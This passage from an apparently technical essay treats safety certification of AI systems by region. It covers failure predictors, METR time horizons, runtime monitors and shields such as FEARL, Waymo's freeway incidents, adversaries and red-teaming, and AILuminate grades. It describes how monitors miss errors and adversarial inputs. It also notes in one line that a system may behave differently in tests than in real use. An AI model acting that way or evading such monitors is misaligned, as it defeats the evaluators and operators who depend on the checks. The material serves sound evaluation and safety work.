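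The better assessor helps most at the strict limits, but at the 1% limit the operator still has to reject 92% of the questions. These shares also don't guarantee that the limit will hold on new questions. An operator who wants a guarantee with a stated confidence has to test the threshold on fresh data, for example with Learn-then-Test.

The models in PredictaBoard are old. Newer methods use more than the question's text. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations just before it starts to answer. The probes predict the model's success rate on mathematics and coding problems, and a system can use these predictions to send each problem to the model most likely to solve it. The probes require access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model do not have.

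Another option is to ask the model. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), four models rated themselves on several dimensions, once with numbers and once with phrases such as "to a large extent". The ratings related to competence agreed strongly between the two formats, so they are not random noise, but a model can still be consistently wrong about itself.

### Rating what a task demands

An assessor that works from embeddings or activations can accept or reject a request, but nobody can tell a buyer which region of requests it accepts. Task-demand scales give that region named axes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced 18 such scales, called ADeLe, for rating a question's demands from 0 to 5 or more.

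Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A further number is the chance of guessing wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. Rubrics with examples define the levels. GPT-4o applied them to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

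Zhou and colleagues then measure a model's ability on each scale:

1. For each level, select the questions that have this level on the scale and no higher level on any other.
2. Calculate the share of them that the model answers correctly.
3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to these shares.
4. Take the level at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability.

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and correctly answered 62% of the questions selected for that scale. If someone repeated the hardest of these questions 500 times, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. An ability therefore does not depend on the mix of questions, whereas an overall failure rate changes with the deployment profile.

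The abilities on all 18 scales make up the model's profile. With four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand is well above its ability. For more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each of 15 models on the 18 ratings and the guessing number. They compared it with an assessor that uses embeddings and with a fine-tuned language model that reads the question:

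| Questions to predict | AUROC, demand ratings | AUROC, embeddings | AUROC, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On new tasks, the demand ratings predict failures better than the fine-tuned model does, but they have no advantage on familiar tasks. On unseen benchmarks, the embeddings do slightly worse than guessing.

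The 0.84 is not comparable with PredictaBoard's 0.7. Even the embeddings reached 0.81 here, probably because questions from 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty are easier to tell apart than questions from one. *ADeLe*, an article by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, reports an accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That is close to the AUROCs for these models on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87, but an AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the predictions are right.

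Part of the predictive power comes from the design of the tests. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report that an assessor given only how unusual a question was, how long it took and how easy it was to guess reached 0.74 on familiar tasks. Some of this information will not exist in deployment, because real users rarely give a model four answers to choose from. But an assessor without these three numbers reached 0.83, so the other scales contain most of the same information.

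A harder problem for a region report is that two similar phrasings of a question usually get the same ratings, even when the model answers one correctly and the other incorrectly. A region such as "logical reasoning up to level 2" can therefore contain both successes and failures, and splitting it along the same scales will not separate them.

The 15 models are also old. The ADeLe Team acknowledges in a technical post that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed this version, and invites others to help extend the scales. For the strongest of the 15, OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to the tests having too few very hard questions and missing some combinations of demands.

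### Task length as a single axis

METR measures a task only by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, then fits a logistic curve to the models' success rates against human completion time.

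*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's November 2026 update on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original results showed that the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months. In the update, METR adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

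Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours. It is tempting to read this as a region in which the model can work unsupervised, but at 27 hours it fails half the time. The success rate for a task that takes a person $t$ hours, with a horizon of $h$ hours, is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b\,\log_2(h/t)}}$$

where $b$ determines how fast success improves each time the task gets half as long. With an illustrative value of 0.6 for $b$, a 27-hour horizon gives:

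| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 95% | 54 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes |
| 99.9% | 33 seconds |

If the slope stayed the same and horizons doubled every four months, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours in about two and a half years.

The 8-minute figure depends heavily on the slope. With $b = 1$, it would be 67 minutes, and with $b = 0.4$, about half a minute. The formula also assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. If a model makes a careless mistake in 2% of all tasks, whatever their length, it has no 99% horizon. An evaluator who wants a certificate for eight-minute tasks therefore has to run several hundred of them and count the failures.

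An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability may require a success rate below 1% on the harmful task. If the curve has the same slope, the model's success rate would fall that low only on tasks longer than about 5,500 hours, or 2.7 years of full-time work. This figure is an extrapolation, since no test covers tasks of that length, but it still shows that a model can sometimes complete tasks far longer than its horizon.

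The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an 8-minute horizon could be anywhere from 3.5 to 18 minutes. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's data are therefore better suited to tracking progress than to predicting where a model will fail.

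Tasks of equal length can also differ in ways that affect how well a model does them. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A region defined only by task length would group such work with programming tasks that the models do well. The ADeLe Team, whose own scale for the time a task takes resembles METR's measure, similarly argues that a single dimension predicts much less than several.

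Results also differ between benchmarks and daily work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared models' 80% success horizons on METR's scale with their horizons on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The METR-scale horizons, which were extrapolated from general benchmark scores, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But someone at either company who used the benchmark horizon to decide which tasks to delegate would have greatly overestimated the length of task the models could handle.

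### From benchmark scores to future tasks

Any of these axes can define a region, but the evaluator still has to estimate how often the model will fail there. In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test (benchmark accuracy) from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy).

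A model that always answers the same 80 questions on a 100-question test correctly, and the other 20 incorrectly, has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 80%. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% interval for its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the whole pool, runs from about 71% to 87%. Asking each question a thousand times would not narrow this interval, because only new questions would add information about the pool. A region certificate needs the generalized figure, since users will ask questions that are not in the test.

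HIP-LLM, a method by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, estimates how likely a model is to complete a given number of future tasks without failing. With a known failure rate of 1%, the chance of 100 successes in a row is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. In practice the failure rate is uncertain, so the method combines test results with prior beliefs about that rate.

HIP-LLM arranges tasks in a hierarchy. Results on Python affect the estimate for C++, because both belong to coding, but not the estimate for law. HIP-LLM then combines the estimates using weights from the deployment profile. Someone who uses the model only for Python can look at the Python estimate alone, while the developer can look at the combined estimate.

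This borrowing reduces the number of tests each subdomain needs, but it relies on the subdomains being related. If a model writes good Python and poor C++, a few C++ tests may not be enough to correct an estimate raised by its Python results. A region report that labels C++ "safe" should therefore state how much of the evidence comes from C++ tests.

The prior beliefs are open to dispute, so HIP-LLM uses a whole range of them and reports a range of results. A simplified version for a single region shows the effect. An optimist expects a failure rate of around 1% and a pessimist one of around 10%, and each gives the prior the form of a standard beta distribution:

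| Tests, all without a failure | Optimist's chance that the next 100 tasks all succeed | Pessimist's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 91% |

After 50 tests, the answer depends mostly on the choice of prior. If the operator requires a 50% chance of 100 successes, the two priors give different answers about whether the region meets the requirement, so the region is unknown. After 1,000 tests, the choice of prior hardly matters.

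HIP-LLM assumes that every task starts in a new session and that the results are independent. An agent that keeps a memory or works through a long series of steps violates this assumption, because one early mistake can make all the later results wrong. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude such agents from the method's scope.

### Correct answers and safe outcomes

Almost all of this evidence concerns correct answers or completed tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave predicting safety scores to future work, and Zhou and colleagues describe extending their scales to "safety" demands as a promising direction. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) studies propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. An operator could use a propensity scale to mark the boundary of a safe region only if the scale predicted harmful outcomes on individual requests.

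Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues explain why a reliability estimate cannot replace a safety estimate. Reliability covers every failure, while safety concerns only those that cause unacceptable harm. A model that almost always works is therefore unsafe if it occasionally causes a disaster, but one that often gives useless but harmless answers may be safe. Reliability estimates also normally assume that nobody is trying to make the system fail.

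Harmful outcomes are harder to predict than wrong answers because they are rarer. If a system causes harm in 0.1% of requests, 10,000 tests will produce only about ten examples for an assessor to learn from. Even a good assessor, with an AUROC of 0.85 and the same bell curves as before, would prevent only 57% of the harmful outcomes by rejecting the riskiest 10% of requests. To reduce the rate of harm among accepted requests tenfold, the operator would have to reject about 62% of all requests. An attacker could also search for harmful requests that the assessor rates as safe.

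Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, review how robots and other autonomous systems can adjust their reliance on a language model as they learn how often it fails. They point out that tests estimate reliability only for inputs like those tested, and that some errors matter even when rare. To prevent such errors, a system needs an independently verified mechanism that checks actions before the system takes them.

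A second language model does not automatically meet that standard. In one experiment that Samani and Atkeson describe, GPT-4, now an old model, checked 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It wrongly accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and wrongly rejected one of the 55 valid ones. A conventional program could check every plan against the rules of the task.

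## Keeping a certificate valid after release

After release, even a correct label does not help if the system cannot recognise the region. Waymo, whose robotaxis operate in 15 American cities, had this problem in May 2026, when some of its cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past signs closing the ramps. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, new restrictions and corrective measures followed, but in November three more cars entered a closed work zone near San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from every freeway in the state until it shows that its fixes work.

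Closed work zones are obviously unsafe for a robotaxi, but a car can't avoid a closure it doesn't recognise. The California DMV therefore banned Waymo from all freeways, a much larger region but one that is easy to recognise from a map. The ban also removed the freeway driving that had been safe. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that nobody was hurt in the November work-zone incident. Waymo restricted its freeway driving in other states too, and days after the ban it issued two more recalls. In *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, Sinkewicz (2026) links these recalls to closed freeway lanes and to places where people direct traffic by hand.

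An operator has several ways to act on a label:

| Measure | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Checks actions and replaces unsafe ones | Its sensors or its model of the surroundings are wrong |
| Leaving the operating domain safely | Stops the system or hands over to a person | Stopping is itself dangerous, or no person is available |
| Rejecting inputs | Refuses cases where the system will probably fail | It loses many good cases and still accepts bad ones |
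| Restricting tools, places or users | Keeps the system out of a region altogether | Users get around the restriction, or it blocks safe uses too |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Flags inputs unlike the training data | A new kind of input looks familiar to the model |

### When stopping is not safe

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city and took down mobile networks. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Mijares Torres's *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle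 of the street with hazard lights flashing. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

Asking for help works well when one car needs it, but a power cut affects the whole fleet at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 500 cars, if each car asks for help once an hour and each request takes a minute, about eight people can handle the requests. If each car asks ten times an hour, the company needs more than 80. Tests of a single car would not reveal this problem, because the number of other cars that need help is itself an axis of the space of operating conditions.

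California's 2026 rules for automated vehicles let emergency officials close a region to a manufacturer's fleet. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, officials can send an electronic message marking an area to avoid, and the manufacturer must then direct its fleet to leave that area or stay out of it. The cars don't have to recognise the emergency themselves as long as they receive the instruction.

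### Rejecting inputs and detecting unfamiliar ones

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of monitor on a small neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the operating domain. The second checks whether the image's brightness, colour saturation and similar properties are unusual compared with the training images. The third checks whether the activity inside the network is unlike its activity during correct detections.

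The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images. The last column below follows from the published figures:

| Monitors in use | Share of errors caught | Images wrongly rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network activity | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
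| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their classification, and better ones exist. Still, they conclude that systems with such monitors are not available often enough for safety-critical use.

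In tests on deliberately degraded images, the monitor for unfamiliar images rejected every image with strong defocus blur, including the 38% that the network still handled correctly. With a medium level of another kind of blur, the network failed on 39% of images, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those failures.

Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs check how confident the model is, or how far its internal features for an input are from those for the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither quantity measures whether an input is of a new kind. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. A detector based on feature distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes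 a dog from a cat. A detector based on confidence can also wrongly flag an ambiguous image of a familiar kind, because the model is unsure about it. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more training data do not remove the problem.

A region defined by measurable quantities avoids part of this difficulty. Software can compare an aircraft's altitude with a limit using a simple rule that engineers can verify. However, such a rule covers only what the aircraft measures. The operating domain in the runway study requires clear weather, but the images came without weather data, so the monitor could not enforce that condition.

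### Shields that run only where needed

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) give a reason to use a shield even after good test results. They trained more than 250 controllers for a simple simulated navigation task and picked the best five. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a formal verifier found inputs on which each would act unsafely. Both results can be true because 100 collision-free trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%.

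A shield that checked every action prevented all collisions, but it multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40, although it replaced only 5% to 11% of the actions. The 2024 method reduces this time by dividing the input space before deployment. ε-ProVe first labels regions from samples, and a formal verifier then rechecks every region labelled safe. The shield runs only in the remaining regions. In the navigation task, it was active in 29% to 45% of the steps, and computing time was 13 to 22 times that of the unshielded controller.

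Looking up the current region also takes time. The division produced about 60,000 potentially unsafe regions, so Corsi and colleagues merged neighbouring ones into larger blocks. A block may include some safe inputs, and the shield runs unnecessarily on those, but merging never leaves out an unsafe input.

A shield can also work out the safe region during operation. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms. It samples 1,024 positions near the arm's current one and checks them for collisions in a simulated copy of the scene. It trims the region and repeats until a statistical test passes, then shortens the arm's planned movement to stay inside the region. With the published settings, there is at most a 0.5% chance that collisions fill more than 2% of a region that passed. Over a sequence of ten movements, the chance that at least one region exceeds this limit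 can reach 5%.

If no region passes within 12 rounds, the arm moves towards the centre of the latest candidate, which has no certificate. X-Safe also assumes that obstacles stay almost still and that the simulated copy shows them in the right place. A person who reaches into the workspace could violate both assumptions.

### FEARL: verifying a small part of a large model

FEARL, a method that Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, published in June, is for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. It leaves the large model that interprets them unverified and gives the final choice of action to a small network:

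1. The controller, a large model, reads the camera image and the instruction. It summarizes them in a list of numbers between −1 and 1, called the context.
2. The safety module, a network with two layers of 32 neurons, receives the context and the readings of simple sensors, such as laser distances. It chooses the action.
3. Before deployment, ε-ProVe divides the safety module's possible inputs into a certified part and an uncertified part.
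4. During operation, the robot carries out the module's action directly if the current input is in the certified part. Otherwise, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

One safety property for indoor navigation forbids the robot from driving forward when three central laser rays all measure 20 centimetres or less. The property has to hold for every possible context, so that the controller does not take a forbidden action even if it misreads the image or the instruction.

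This protection has small gaps because the certified labels in FEARL's experiments come from random samples, without the formal recheck used in the 2024 method. In the simulations, the target was 99.99% confidence that violations fill at most 0.5% of the certified volume. A controller that keeps producing the same context could encounter the same violation repeatedly. The property also does not cover a thin obstacle that only one ray hits.

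### The three bounds

Corsi and colleagues use an occupancy factor $\bar d$ to work out from the certified volume what can happen during use. The factor compares how often the robot visits its most visited spot with how often it would do so if it spread its time evenly over the whole space. Let $\mu$ be the certified share of the volume and $\rho$ the largest share of it that may be wrongly labelled. Then

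$$\text{violation rate} \le \rho\,\bar d\,\mu$$

$$\text{share of steps with the shield active} \le \bar d\,(1-\mu)$$

$$\text{loss of performance} \le T\,\bar d\,(1-\mu)\,R_{\max}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in a run and $R_{\max}$ is the highest score a run can achieve. The violation bound holds with the confidence of the labels and uses the robot's visits with the shield on. The other two use its visits with the shield off, because the shield can change where the robot goes.

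Suppose that 90% of the volume is certified, up to 0.5% of that is wrongly labelled, and the occupancy factor is 4. The violation rate is then at most $0.005 \times 4 \times 0.9 = 1.8\%$, and the shield is active in at most $4 \times 0.1 = 40\%$ of the steps, even though only a tenth of the volume is uncertified. If the robot spread its time evenly across the volume, the limits would be 0.45% and 10%. If it never entered the uncertified part, the shield would not run. All of these figures depend on where the robot goes, so they can't be calculated from the certified volume alone.

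The performance bound is much looser. In a run of 500 steps, the bound in the example allows a loss of up to $500 \times 4 \times 0.1 = 200$ times the highest possible score, so it doesn't rule out any possible loss. The uncertified share would have to be under 0.05% to bring the bound below the highest possible score.

An occupancy factor of 4 is also optimistic for a space with many axes. In one of FEARL's indoor tasks, the safety module receives 11 distances and 12 context numbers, which makes 23 axes. If the robot used only half the range on each axis, the factor would be at least $2^{23}$, or about 8.4 million, and all three limits would be useless. The bounds are therefore more helpful for understanding what to improve than for predicting a failure rate.

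### What the experiments found

Corsi and colleagues tested FEARL in simulation with several controllers. One of them was built on SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf model that turns images and instructions into robot actions:

| Task | Certified volume | Violation rate without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground (two-dimensional) | 99.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.09% |
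| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 0.74% |

No violations occurred in any task with the shield on, which is encouraging. But even 300 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 1%.

The two indoor rows show that certified volume is a poor guide to performance in use. The SmolVLA version has the larger certified volume, but the shield replaced about nine times as many of its actions as it did for the custom version. The SmolVLA version also lost 12 percentage points of success, compared with 2 for the custom version. It probably entered the uncertified part more often or chose unsafe actions there more often. A replacement action only has to be safe, so it can take the robot away from its goal.

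The team then ran an indoor version on a real wheeled robot, with 77.1% of the volume certified. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 11 times and never collided. Without the shield, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs, or five out of 18. If the shield had no effect, a difference this large in its favour would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But 18 runs without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to 15%. The shield was active in 7.8% of steps, although 22.9% of the volume was uncertified.

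The labels for the real robot were weaker than those in simulation because ε-ProVe drew only 100 samples per area instead of 3,500. If 0.5% of an area's volume is unsafe, there is a 61% chance that all 100 samples will be safe and the area will pass.

The certificate also depends on the laser. When a ray returns no valid reading, the robot's software records 3 metres, the value for open space, so if an obstacle returns no signal, both the safety module and the shield will treat the path as clear. Corsi and colleagues therefore make the guarantee conditional on correctly calibrated sensors. They also restrict the method to dangers that simple sensors can measure, which excludes a glass too close to the edge of a table, because a laser cannot detect that.

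### What voids a certificate

A certificate covers a particular system under particular conditions, and either can change after release.

The mix of cases inside a region can shift. Suppose a customer-service assistant is allowed to fail on at most 1% of billing questions. It fails on 0.5% of simple questions and 8% of disputed charges. If disputes make up 5% of billing questions, the region's failure rate is 0.875% and the label "safe" is correct. If a price rise doubles their share to 10%, the rate rises to 1.25%, which is above the limit, even though the assistant has not changed. Billing questions may be no more frequent than before, so counting cases per region would not reveal the problem. Such a shift also breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction requires.

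A new version of the model voids every label based on tests of the old one, unless someone can show that the change does not affect the results. The company that narrowed its domain to 32 cells would have to repeat all 9,600 runs for each version. A new tool or permission creates regions that nobody has tested, even if the model stays the same. For example, tests of an assistant that could only draft emails provide no evidence about what happens when it can send them.

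FEARL's structure limits how much the developer has to redo after an update. If the developer replaces only the large controller, the division of the safety module's inputs remains correct, because it covers every context the new controller could produce. However, the new controller may visit different parts of the input space, so the developer needs to measure violations, shield use and success rates again. If the safety module changes, the developer has to rerun ε-ProVe, which took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes to run in the simulated tasks.

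Finally, test results lose their value if a system behaves differently in tests than in real use.

### Certificates and adversaries

Random sampling can show that failures are rare, but an adversary needs to find only one. If a system fails on 0.5% of the cases in a region, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ independent tries is $1-0.995^n$. That is 5% for 10 tries, 39% for 100 and 99.3% for 1,000. These figures assume the adversary tries cases at random, and someone who learns from each attempt will usually need fewer tries.

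Of the three kinds of certificate, only a proof for every condition in the region remains valid against an adversary, who has no reason to follow the deployment profile or pick cases at random. Even this proof applies only while the system stays in the region and its sensors are accurate, and an adversary may be able to push the system out of the region or corrupt its sensor readings.

Monitors are not a dependable substitute for such a proof. Dario and colleagues classify adversarial images as errors within familiar data because they look almost the same as ordinary images, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs is not designed to catch them. A monitor of the network's activity might catch them, but in the runway experiment it missed 80% of ordinary errors.

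When evaluators cannot prove that a region is safe, they can search it for failures using skilled testers, software or both, which is called red-teaming. If they find a failure, the region is not safe throughout. If they find none, they can report only the effort they made, for example that ten experts found no failure in 200 hours. This does not give a failure rate, and a more skilled team might find a failure, so the report should state the testers' skills, access and time.

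Operators can also limit the number of tries per account. With a 0.5% failure rate and 20 independent tries, each account has about a 10% chance of producing a failure. But an adversary with 50 accounts still gets 1,000 tries. To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 random tries below 5%, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 19,500. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence takes about 58,000 tests without a failure, and the certificate would still cover only random tries.

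### Expiry dates, monitoring and retesting

Regulated industries usually set an expiry date for a certificate or require regular inspections. In the European Union, a medical device certificate is valid for at most five years before renewal. The airworthiness certificate of a small private aircraft in the United States has no expiry date, but the aircraft generally may not fly unless it has passed an inspection in the past 12 months.

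California's rules for automated vehicles combine several of these measures. CPUC (2026), the state's utilities regulator, explains in a letter to Waymo that a manufacturer must name its operating domain when it applies to the DMV for a deployment permit. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) gives the date of the DMV's latest approval of the domain and the two vehicle models it applies to. Testing permits last two years, and a new two-year period begins when the DMV approves a change to a driverless test's operating parameters.

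Problems can arise before a certificate's fixed term ends. The California DMV had last approved Waymo's domain in November 2025, and the freeway ban came less than a year later. The DMV therefore also collects data every month or quarter and can request information about particular incidents. Manufacturers have to keep refining their safety case, the document that explains why they consider the system safe.

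The DMV also stopped requiring manufacturers to report every time a test driver switched off the automated system, including routine and precautionary cases, because the reports gave it little insight into safety. An intervention now counts only if the driver is responding to a malfunction that keeps the system from doing its part of the driving reliably.

Operators can monitor how often each region occurs as well as how often the system fails. In the braking example, the total failure rate is 0.98% when unlit roads make up 5% of use. If the other two regions stay in the same proportion to each other, the total passes the 1% limit once unlit roads exceed about 5.1% of use. The operator can calculate this threshold before release.

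Changes in how often each region is used are much easier to detect than changes in the rate of rare failures. If a region's share of use rises from 5% to 10%, it will account for about 100 of the next 1,000 cases instead of 50. If a failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the operator will see about two failures in 1,000 cases instead of one, which could easily be chance. But region frequencies don't show whether the mix of cases within a region has changed, so the operator also has to examine a random sample of cases from each region.

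An evaluator can list the triggers for retesting in the region report, together with the labels that each one affects:

| Trigger | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|
| New model version | Labels based on tests become unknown until retested |
| New tool or permission | Regions where the system can use it become unknown |
| A region becomes more or less common | Its label stays, but the total failure rate and the classified share by use need recalculation |
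| The mix of cases inside a region shifts | A label based on expected use becomes unknown |
| A confirmed failure in a region certified without exceptions | The label is wrong, or an assumption behind it is |
| More failures than the tolerated rate can explain | The region becomes certified unsafe if the evidence meets the required confidence |

The right reaction to a single failure differs between the last two rows. If a proof covers every condition, one failure is enough reason to withdraw the certificate and look for the error. At a tolerated rate of 1%, one failure is little evidence that the region is unsafe, since certifying it as unsafe takes 118 failures in 10,000 cases. An operator who waits for that many failures may allow a lot of harm, so it makes sense to set a lower threshold at which the label changes to unknown and the system stops operating in that region until a retest.

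## From a region report to a decision, and the case for a single verdict

After an evaluator has labelled the regions, somebody still has to decide whether to release the system, buy it or permit it. Many of these decisions have only two outcomes, such as whether a hospital signs a contract or a regulator grants a licence. The decision-maker then has to turn the region report into a yes or a no, and may do it worse than the evaluator would.

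### The case for one verdict

AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, gives each system one overall grade for nontechnical users deciding whether to release, buy or permit it (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a risk label that will condense the results further for use in procurement and corporate governance.

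A report with a hundred regions can be of little use to readers who can't follow it, even if every label is correct. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) identifies 57 ways in which 26 benchmarks could mislead people deciding on deployment. It includes intelligibility among its five dimensions of reliability, alongside correctness and comprehensiveness.

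Buyers also need to compare systems. They can't rank region reports if each vendor chooses its own axes, but a fixed test with a fixed scale gives them a ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is the newest attempt to provide one. It introduced an index on December 1 that combines five evaluations of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. MLCommons points to car safety ratings as a precedent. In one large market, the share of cars with five stars rose from almost nothing to more than 86% over several decades. Laws and technology also changed over that time, so the figure doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, but manufacturers do have a reason to earn five stars because they can advertise them.

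A single verdict takes far less testing than a region report. At a 1% limit, one claim about expected use requires 299 clean tests, while certifying 100 regions with the same overall confidence requires 75,700.

People may also agree more readily on a verdict than on its components. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), nine reviewers judged the same 40 chatbot responses. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.54 on how far it treated harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 on how much practical help it gave. Different component scores can lead to the same verdict, so some of the disagreement remains unresolved but doesn't show in the verdict.

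### How AILuminate grades a system

The benchmark's official test sends a chatbot 12,000 private prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, privacy and self-harm. A group of specialized language models then flags responses that violate the rules, and the chatbot's score is the percentage flagged.

Most of the grades depend on how this score compares with that of a reference system. In version 1.0, MLCommons took the two best-scoring models that had fewer than 15 billion parameters and openly available weights, and used the worse of their two scores. The last column shows what the rule would mean if the reference score were 4%:

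| Grade | Rule | Violating responses, reference at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violating responses | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score | Up to 2% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score | 2–6% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference score | 6–12% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score | 12% or more |

MLCommons applies the same rule to each hazard separately, so AILuminate also provides a region report with one axis. These hazard grades can show a weakness that is lost in the overall grade. Suppose all 12 hazards have equally many prompts, and a system violates the rules in 1% of responses for eleven of them and 30% for the twelfth. Its overall score is 3.4%, so it gets a "Good" overall. If the reference score for the twelfth hazard is also 4%, the system gets a "Poor" on that hazard.

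The safety benchmark has since reached version 1.4, with the same five grades. Maple and colleagues used its rules to test eight open-weight models. On ordinary prompts, without attacks, 11.08% of responses were violations, ranging from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. They used only 24 prompts per hazard, chosen partly by how models responded to them, so these figures are not estimates for the full benchmark.

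A grade based on a reference system also sets no tolerated failure rate. MLCommons' results page *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble* covers an anonymous system tested on a Chinese version of AILuminate that is still under development. On that page, the "Good" band for weapons of mass destruction runs from 29.8% to 89.5% violating responses because the reference system did so badly. Ghosh and colleagues add that errors by the evaluating models can make a system's plausible range span several grades. An evaluator using a region report's three labels could answer "unknown" in such a case, but AILuminate still assigns a grade.

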